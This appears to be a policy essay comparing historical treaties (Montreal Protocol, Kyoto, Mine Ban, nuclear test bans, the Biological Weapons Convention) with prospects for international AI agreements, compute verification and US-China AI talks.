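A 50% cut would not have saved the ozone layer. The negotiators could accept such a weak start because they had also agreed on a way to strengthen it. Panels of independent experts review the science and the available technology at least every four years. Under the *Montreal Protocol*, the parties can then deepen the cuts by consensus or, if all efforts to reach it fail, by a two-thirds vote. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them, without further ratification.

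That removes the slowest of the four stages from every later round. In 1990, the parties turned the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. Adding new chemicals is slower because it takes a formal amendment, which each country must ratify. The parties have adopted five amendments, the latest in Kigali in 2016.

The drafters also made the stricter limit the default. The cut would rise from 20% to 50% automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. If governments could not agree, the stricter limit would take effect, whereas in most international bodies disagreement blocks stricter limits.

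An AI treaty would need a similar way to update its limits, because a limit on training that seems sensible today may be useless after two years of more efficient methods. But a government that can be outvoted on AI may think it is risking its military position, rather than a refrigeration industry as with CFCs, and it would probably demand a veto or an easy way to leave.

Enforcement was less impressive than the voting rules. The parties took several years to agree on a procedure for countries that miss their targets, and it relies on self-reporting, expressions of concern and help with compliance. In 2018, scientists reported from atmospheric measurements that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical the treaty had banned since 2010, were rising. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced them to illegal production in China.

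### Science, profit or design

People who want to copy the Montreal Protocol disagree about what made it work. The timing supports the scientific explanation, because talks had produced no limits before the ozone hole was reported and produced a treaty two years later. However, governments signed before researchers had established that CFCs caused the hole. DuPont credited science for changing its position, but a company has good reason to cite science even if it also expects to profit.

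Falkner (2005) objects to accounts in which governments act and companies comply. He argues that firms shape the rules because they direct the technology that makes a rule practical. The ozone treaty's experience with methyl bromide, a poisonous gas that farmers used to sterilise soil, supports this view. The gas came under the same treaty design and expert reviews as other ozone-depleting chemicals, but the industry's interests were different. American farmers lobbied hard to keep it and secured exemptions that delayed the phase-out by years, although researchers had found that replacing it was relatively easy.

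Profit does less to explain why almost every country eventually joined. Most had no chemical company that would gain from selling substitutes, and India feared having to buy them from the companies that would. Trade limits and the fund gave such countries a reason to sign, and Barrett stresses these incentives in his work on treaties. Industry seems to have had the most influence on how quickly the cuts could deepen. The treaty's design seems to have mattered most for how many countries accepted them, and the ozone hole probably determined the timing.

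This makes copying only one part less likely to work. Better treaty rules may be the easiest part to transfer to AI, since lawyers can write them at any time, but the methyl bromide case suggests that rules alone will not overcome determined opposition from industry.

### Kyoto and the Mine Ban Treaty

Two treaties of the 1990s help distinguish quick negotiation from quick results. The Kyoto Protocol limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, and the Mine Ban Treaty prohibited anti-personnel landmines. The first interval in the table starts when governments decided to negotiate or, for landmines, when Canada challenged them to negotiate.

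| Treaty | Start | Signature or adoption | Time taken | Entry into force | Further time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | March 1985 | September 1987 | 30 months | January 1989 | 15 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | December 1997 | 32 months | February 2005 | 86 months |
| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1996 | December 1997 | 14 months | March 1999 | 15 months |

Kyoto's negotiators were about as fast as Montreal's, and they copied the same structure of a framework convention followed by a protocol with a two-part participation clause. The clause required at least 55 parties to ratify, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36%, never ratified, and without Russia's 17% the remaining countries had only 47%. Russia could therefore decide whether the treaty took effect, and it ratified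 only in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. A participation clause can thus give great bargaining power to the last country whose ratification is needed.

The Kyoto Protocol lacked the trade limits that made staying out of the ozone treaty unattractive. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. But it could avoid this by refusing a target for that period or by leaving the treaty. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011. Trade limits would have been hard to apply to Kyoto, because fossil fuels go into making nearly everything that countries trade, and oil and coal companies had nothing like DuPont's new refrigerants to sell instead.

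The landmine campaigners overcame a different problem, a consensus rule that let any military power block a ban. Talks in Geneva on a weapons convention had used that rule and ended in May 1996 with only modest restrictions. Five months later, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Only governments that wanted a ban had to take part. Austria prepared a draft, and a network of campaign groups had already spent four years arguing for a ban.

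At the final talks in Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join the treaty. Neither did Russia, China, India or Pakistan. In Ottawa, 122 states signed. The treaty needed ratification by any 40 states to take effect, so no single country could delay it.

### When the absent states are the ones that matter

The Mine Ban's supporters quickly gained a text without loopholes by leaving the consensus forum. More than 160 states have joined, and members have destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. The ban also had some effect on states that did not join. The United States made little use of such mines for decades, although it approved supplying them to Ukraine in 2024.

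A treaty without the great powers can last as long as its members do not feel threatened by countries outside it. Russia never accepted the mine ban treaty, and its forces laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty. They had kept to the ban for years but no longer felt able to do so next to a hostile neighbour that was not bound by it.

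An AI treaty without the leading powers would do little to reduce the risk, and its members could come under pressure to leave, as Finland did. If France, for example, agreed to hold back and later became able to build a frontier model, it would feel that same pressure.

Middle powers could gain more influence by combining the Mine Ban Treaty's selective membership with the Montreal Protocol's trade limits. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose roughly this, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Under their plan, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would admit AI products to their combined markets only if the developer had passed mandatory tests and independent audits. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a related call for an international AI agency. LaForge and Orr want a common programme in time for the Geneva AI summit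 in June 2027.

The proposal could change how American companies behave even if the United States doesn't sign, since a company that needs foreign customers has to follow the rules in their countries. It would not affect a model that a developer keeps for its own research or sells only to its own government. Foreign countries also depend on American companies, as their governments found when Washington cut off their access to Anthropic's models. This differs from the CFC treaty, where outsiders needed what the members sold, because the likely outsiders to an AI agreement make the product.

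### Treaty texts on the shelf

The deadlock between the great powers may not last, and a government that suddenly wants an agreement will need a text to sign. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties that negotiators draft in calm periods and use after a crisis. Their example is the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. A full American-led draft existed years before enough governments supported it in 2016.

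They think such a text needs a fixed core that sets out the scope, the main obligations and, in general terms, how to manage compliance. Governments should then be able to add modules that suit the crisis, because a rule for AI-designed pathogens would be little use after a financial crash. The text should also include a way to amend it, and existing bodies should do as much of the enforcement as possible. Governments could also agree in advance on "red lines", such as AI assistance with biological weapons, and on the procedures that would start if someone crossed one.

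Drafting is easier in calm conditions partly because, as Wilkinson and colleagues put it, governments can defer the difficult questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty. This deferral is also the main objection to drafting in advance. The pandemic treaty still cannot take effect because its negotiators postponed a question of this kind. AI drafts with the same gaps might let governments sign within weeks and then leave them stuck. The Kigali draft had the advantage of fitting into a 29-year-old treaty with working committees, a fund and voting rules.

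Who writes the draft also matters. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft international agreement to prevent its premature development. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track the specialised chips it requires and stop research that brings superintelligence closer, but existing AI applications could continue. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues for a similar prohibition on the grounds that nobody knows how to control such systems.

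A draft from outside government can save officials months of work on definitions and thresholds, and it makes the idea of a treaty less vague. But Austria and the United States, which drafted texts on landmines and hydrofluorocarbons, would be bound by the result and could trade concessions for it, whereas MIRI has no concessions to offer. MIRI's draft also contains technical limits that will become outdated, so somebody would have to keep revising it for years without knowing whether anyone will want it.

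Lawyers have started to supply texts and arguments too. After AI company leaders issued public warnings in September 2026, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) called for urgent legal work. Two months later, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argued that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. As in the models discussed earlier, this conclusion depends on how much harm each side expects from a catastrophe compared with what it expects to gain from winning.

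Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow for verification, reporting and independent audits. If they are right, negotiators could start with which checks to accept instead of spending the first year on whether checks are possible. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), researchers from several countries including China, take up the same question in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*.

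### Institutions that can act on the first day

Besides drafted texts, governments need institutions that can tell them what has just gone wrong. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want AI safety institutes, most of which currently advise and monitor, to have formal crisis mandates and the money to carry them out. Governments would decide beforehand which events trigger the emergency powers and how parliaments keep those powers in check. The Financial Stability Board could extend its existing arrangements for coordinating in a financial crisis to shocks caused by AI, without waiting for a treaty.

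The 18-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows what can happen when a government acts without such a mandate. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon researchers reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. About a day later, the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign user. Anthropic said the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Rasser proposes a permanent review agency with a range of milder remedies, and a way for allies to recognise each other's assessments.

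The episode was fast, as advocates of crisis powers want, but it was hard for anyone abroad to trust because they could not tell whether the danger was real. An institute that had tested the models beforehand could have given other governments a reason to act together.

Most existing institutes are far from filling that role. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one, yet the main American testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, while Britain's institute has almost $90 million. No federal law requires American companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. China's government has more power over companies, but that power is split among several agencies, and many of the best technical experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to a model. *Radical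 Optionality* recommends that governments fix the information problem first, through reporting duties, secure channels and whistleblower protection, because these steps do not slow AI companies much.

| Preparation | Stage it would shorten | What would remain slow |
|---|---|---|
| Modular draft treaties | Talks to signature | Enforcement and sharing the burden |
| The MIRI draft | Talks to signature | Persuading the United States and China to want a halt |
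| Martin and Kelly's model | Talks to signature | Consent to outside audits |
| Institutes with crisis mandates | Warning to talks, and entry into force to changed behaviour | Passing the national laws that create the mandates |
| Limits that a vote can tighten | Ratification of later changes | Ratification of the first treaty |

None of the preparation in the table does much to speed up the first ratification, the stage the Council of Europe's convention has been at since 2024. Governments could agree to apply a treaty provisionally from the day they sign it, which international law permits, or write common standards into their own rules, as bank regulators did with Basel III. Both options depend on national leaders being willing to act before their legislatures have voted.

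### Looking for the CFC substitute

Refrigerator owners did not care which gas cooled their food, as long as it worked. The ideal substitute in AI would likewise do the job that customers pay for without the dangerous feature. This looks feasible for some risks. A hospital that uses AI to read scans does not need a model that can break into computer networks, so a developer could remove that ability or restrict access to it and lose few customers.

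The comparison with CFCs is less reassuring for the risk of losing control. CFCs damaged the ozone layer as a side effect, whereas a superintelligent system would be valuable and dangerous for the same reason, its ability to outperform people at almost everything, so a weaker system would not really be a substitute. CFCs were also one product among many for DuPont, while frontier models are the main business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which in that respect are more like oil companies than chemical companies.

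Fist, Khan and colleagues propose something close to a partial substitute in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, although they do not describe it that way. Their proposal concerns AI systems that carry out AI research. Governments would set thresholds at which this becomes severely risky. If developers passed one, governments would give them incentives to move staff and computers from the riskiest research to other work, such as making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The companies would keep earning money, and investors would have less reason to fight the rules. Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, but they think it will be impossible to do well without preparation now.

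Existing models have many uses that companies have not yet developed, so that alternative could probably make a lot of money. But a competitor who ignored the threshold might soon have a model that made the older ones worthless. DuPont did not face this problem after 1987, because a company that kept selling CFCs had only an old product with a shrinking market.

DuPont's example suggests looking for a developer that would gain from strict rules. This might be a company that leads in safety testing, or in secure chips that can verify what a data centre is running. It would have a commercial reason to lobby for requirements that its competitors would struggle to meet, and they would accuse it of using safety to shut them out. The accusation might be true, as it partly was of DuPont, but that would not make the rules less useful.

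## Agreements between military rivals and the time that verification takes

Military rivals usually want a way to check on each other before they give anything up, because a government that secretly broke an arms agreement could gain a decisive military advantage. That is a greater danger than a manufacturer secretly breaking the Montreal Protocol to sell some extra refrigerant. Designing such checks has often taken years, and sometimes decades. But some agreements between enemies took less than two weeks because they needed no new checks.

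### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In 1946, less than a year after dropping atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. A group of officials and scientists led by the diplomat Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity corporation, developed the idea. A UN authority would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material, and would inspect the civilian reactors that countries ran themselves.

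According to a history excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, such a radical plan won wide support because people expected atomic weapons to destroy cities in the next major war, ordinary politics seemed to have failed, and many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned for control. This support is described in the same history as tenuous and fleeting.

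Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN on 14 June 1946, added swift penalties for violators. He also insisted that no country be allowed to use its Security Council veto to escape them.

The Soviet Union objected to the order of the steps. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would keep them until the new authority was working, and nobody could say how long that would take. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union would have to open its mines and laboratories and stop developing its own bomb. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, then work out controls afterwards. The Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb at the time, and under Gromyko's plan the United States would have lost its monopoly before anyone could check for such a program.

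Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. A minimum-participation clause would not have helped, because the two countries could have joined on the same day and still disagreed about who had to act first.

Inspection and the veto made the dispute worse. Foreign inspectors travelling through Stalin's closed state could have mapped its military industry for American bombers. The United States could usually count on a majority in the Security Council, so without a veto the Soviet government expected to lose any vote on penalties. In December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

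Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and many Americans did not want to give up theirs. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. He sees a similar difficulty with AI if a large lead could become permanent, because the leading country would gain little from letting its rival monitor it.

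### Ten days in Moscow

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began formal talks on a nuclear test ban in October 1958, when fallout from atmospheric tests was alarming the public. The talks stalled over underground tests, which seismometers could not always tell from earthquakes. Western governments wanted to inspect suspicious sites, but Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would be spies. By early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not figures from technical experts.

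In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. During the crisis, messages between their leaders took hours to send, translate and deliver. In June 1963, the governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. The link required no inspection and gave neither side a military advantage.

The dispute over inspections was still unresolved months after the crisis, but the crisis seems to have made both leaders more willing to accept a smaller agreement. President Kennedy called for a test ban in a conciliatory speech on 10 June 1963, and on 2 July Khrushchev offered to leave underground tests out of the ban. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished on 25 July. Their treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, most of which each side could detect with its own instruments. It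 entered into force on 10 October, 87 days after the Moscow talks began.

Other causes contributed to this speed. The United States and Britain had published a draft of a partial ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. By July 1963, Khrushchev was also quarrelling openly with China, which gave him another reason to improve relations with the West.

The superpowers then moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after 1963 than before. States did not adopt a treaty against all tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force. According to Daley, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the treaty's verification system.

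### Eight days without a treaty

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its short-range, land-based nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later, on 5 October, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps. The two announcements covered thousands of warheads without a signed agreement.

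Two months earlier, the same leaders had signed START I, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, after nine years of negotiations. It did not enter into force until 1994. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the treaty's inspections, some of which took place at short notice. At certain sites, inspectors from the other country were present around the clock and examined every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item.

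The 1991 withdrawals avoided all this partly because the weapons had become a burden. The Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe had collapsed, so many American short-range weapons in Germany could reach only countries that were now friendly. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, American officials also worried about who would control the Soviet weapons. The United States was probably better off withdrawing its own weapons even if Gorbachev did nothing, which made it easy to go first. Some limits on AI may also benefit a country even if its rival does nothing, such as human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the American and Chinese leaders endorsed in 2024.

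Because the withdrawals included no inspections, neither side could count the warheads the other destroyed. American officials later accused Russia of failing to keep all its promises.

### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applied the same approach to weapons that one side still wanted. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no formal inspection process. States signed it less than three years after Britain proposed a draft in 1969. The United States had renounced such weapons on its own before the signing.

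The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Defectors eventually exposed the programme, but the first important one left only in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect.

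Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concern for companies' proprietary information. Daley also mentions disputes over biodefence and export controls. He draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare biological weapons with missile silos. A silo is easy to spot and has no civilian purpose, whereas the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or weapons, so an inspector looking for weapons would see legitimate companies' secrets. An AI data centre falls somewhere in between, because its size and power supply make it easy to spot, but the same chips can serve customers, researchers and spies.

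Some bans have worked without inspectors. In a passage included in AI Safety Fundamentals, the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that fear of retaliation deters violations more than treaties do. During the Second World War, Germany did not use poison gas against armies that could retaliate with gas, although it murdered millions of defenceless people with it. Japan used gas against China, which had none. Scharre adds that the "no gas" rule worked partly because it was so simple. The threat of retaliation is less useful against secret AI development, because a rival may have fallen too far behind to respond by the time it notices.

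### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, began in Geneva in 2014. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that the landmine campaigners abandoned in 1996. The convention's 128 members still decide by consensus.

In 2023, the convention's members told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025). By August 2026, the number had risen above 70, including 66 members of the convention by Stop Killer Robots' (2026) count. The UN General Assembly also urged the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations".

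The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. It included a text defining the weapons. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes this text, which took 12 years to reach, as a first step towards treaty talks.

In October, 163 states, or 84% of UN members, backed a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations. That is far more than the third that Finnemore and Sikkink suggest a norm needs before it spreads by itself. But the convention decides by consensus, so a large majority has little power there. When its members met in November, around 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

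The five-day conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to continue talks on autonomous weapons for two more years. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The experts will recommend whether it should be binding. Brazil had joined six other countries in proposing immediate negotiations, and its ambassador said, "Diplomats are very slow" (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, but the UN's disarmament chief said a binding one was still possible (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

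The delay probably makes agreement harder, because as more armies come to depend on weapons that use AI, more governments will have a reason to protect those weapons. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine already use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones.

Supporters could leave the consensus forum, as the landmine campaigners did, but this would not make the opponents join or make the rules easier to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious effort. A drone looks the same whether or not a person approves each strike, and a software update could change whether one does. But the November dispute was about whether to have binding rules at all, so verification does not seem to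 be the main reason for the delay so far.

### What inspectors would look for

Rules on frontier AI development should be easier to check than rules on AI weapons, because training the largest models requires thousands of specialised chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into tracking new chips, finding hidden existing ones, and making sure that no one uses monitored chips to break the rules.

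New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The supply chain depends on ASML, the Taiwanese manufacturers and three producers of the fast memory that AI chips need. Existing chips are harder to track. A public count traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest but would still miss about a million.

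Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. With 100, the facility fits in a 12-metre container. The evidence for the 10-megawatt detection limit comes from a single study, in which image-analysis software found every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but they would face governments that were trying to hide their data centres.

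A hidden site matters more under some rules than others. Many proposed agreements would cap the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each of three possible caps if each H100 performed 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

| Hidden site | Cap of 10²⁴ | Cap of 10²⁵ | Cap of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
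| 1,000 chips | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 chips | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Two of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey cap training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP. Any single site large enough to exceed that cap within a few years would probably be visible to satellites. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, a site too small for satellites to identify could exceed it within a month. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), uses the lower cap and would require monitoring of groups of chips as small as 16 H100s.

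Even a high cap would become harder to check over time, because governments would have to lower it as training methods improved. They could restrict the research behind these improvements, but that would also be difficult to verify. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and says some are not ready to use. A cheater could also link several small sites, each harder to notice than a single large one.

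Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still need to know what its chips are doing. They could rerun part of a declared training run on a computer that both sides trust and check that the results match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all the methods in use.

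None of this would prove that a model is safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear arms control, where inspectors can rely on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. Inspectors of AI could measure the size of a training run, but nobody has a comparable test for whether the resulting model will cause harm.

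### How long the tools would take

Published estimates of how long verification takes to set up vary widely, mostly because some methods require much more access than others. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a much longer estimate for security features inside the chips, which could confirm how a country uses its chips while revealing fewer of its secrets.

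| Method | Published estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Immediately, with access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence | Relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test, then installation | Scher and Thiergart |
| Full checks on computation in data centres | A few years; judged feasible after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
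| Verification features built into new chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to deploy | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

These periods begin when serious work starts. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test the secure processor in less than two years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed the use of such devices for verification as early-stage research.

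Baker and colleagues think an AI disaster or near miss could lead rivals to cooperate as quickly as the Cuban missile crisis did, but perhaps only if they can check each other's compliance. If governments wait for a disaster before funding verification tools, those that take six or more years to develop will be ready long after the public has lost interest.

Governments could shorten the wait by accepting inspectors, but this would expose more of their secrets. The Soviet Union faced the same choice over underground tests. Better technology may not remove the problem. Daley points out that software good enough to detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless data. A series of routine reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. Governments that fear this could share less, which would leave more doubt about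 their compliance and lead their rivals to demand more access.

Domestic opponents can exploit that doubt. In the test-ban debate, they pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but opponents assumed it would be easy and supporters assumed it would be hard. Daley recommends testing AI monitoring equipment jointly before governments commit to positions. The tests should measure what sensitive information the equipment reveals as well as what it detects.

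### An agreement that gets harder to keep

Verification would also have to improve after an agreement began. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has to discover this and respond before the follower catches up. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years later, because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause.

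When the countries have less time to respond, they need more monitoring to deter cheating. In the example, the monitoring costs more than a country gains from cooperating once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19 of the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 32. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree, because they would need a catch-up time of about 14 months, longer than they have even on the first day.

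These dates come from an invented scenario with assumed costs and benefits, so they are not forecasts. The model also doesn't account for the secrets that monitoring exposes. But the mechanism seems plausible, and it is a problem for long pauses. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, nearly twice as long as Gan's example allows even with the cheaper monitoring. An agreement that also limited chip production would presumably last longer, because a cheater would have less new computing power.

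### Starting with what rivals can already see

Governments may not need to wait for every verification tool before they reach an agreement. The Partial Test Ban Treaty relied on each side's own instruments, and in 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit long-range missiles and to verify compliance with satellites and other national means. Inspectors did not start visiting missile bases until the late 1980s.

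An early AI agreement could be similarly modest. Daley considers one in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Both could keep developing AI, but each would be less likely to be surprised by the other. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could provide some evidence about undeclared runs while engineers work on better verification tools. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 requires even less, because it involves no inspections.

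Harack and colleagues think national intelligence can broadly reveal another country's activities, such as its investment in chips and electricity, but not reliably what the chips are computing. Intelligence is also weak public evidence, because other countries cannot easily check it. It may also detect cheating too late. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for more than a decade, and a country that cheated on an AI agreement might need to hide its work for less than a year.

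A narrow rule can also push activity into whatever it leaves out, as the test ban pushed nuclear testing underground. A rule about large training runs would not cover other ways of making a model more capable. Developers can already do this without a new training run by letting the model do more computation when it answers a question. Such a rule would be more useful if governments also used it to try out inspection equipment at a few declared data centres, so that they could agree on a broader rule without another two decades of testing.

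## The United States and China on AI, from first talks to an incident channel

In September 2026, after almost three years of occasional meetings, the United States and China agreed to a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In early December it was still unclear whether the channel existed in practice. The two countries have not agreed to the larger steps of limiting AI development or letting anyone inspect it.

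| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, near San Francisco | Agreement that officials should talk |
| May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | Exchange of views, no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | A dialogue, which only China announced |
| September 2026 | Senior ministers, New York | First AI talks under Trump |
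| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | A dialogue and an incident channel, which both announced |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Spoken promises on military AI and "joint guardrails" |

### From Biden's talks to Trump's

In 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping told their officials to discuss AI. The officials met only once before Biden left office, in Geneva, where the American delegation raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on technology.

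That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make, since neither government had announced any plan to give that decision to a machine, but both included it in their written accounts of the meeting. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* treats it as the forerunner of the 2026 understanding on military AI.

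There was no further progress for 18 months. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman announced that Trump and Xi had decided to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. The White House did not confirm this at the time, according to a news page of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, although Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about AI. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the visit and found a "mutually useful ambiguity". The White House emphasized commercial deals, while the Chinese government emphasized a doctrine of "strategic stability".

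Nearly every advance since 2023 has come at a meeting of the two presidents or in the days before one. In early December 2026, Trump and Xi were about to meet for a record fourth time in a year (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Each meeting gives officials a deadline, which probably explains a good part of the recent speed, so progress could stop again if the presidents fell out.

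### What the September texts contain

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first dialogue on AI and said it was part of the two countries' existing trade talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. On 21 September, ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reported that Bessent had announced an agreement between the two sides on a hotline for AI safety incidents. Trump and Xi confirmed the agreement later that week.

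Each government published its own account. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the American wording, and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) gives the Chinese wording.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super intelligence" or "SI", which it said both sides would use | AI |
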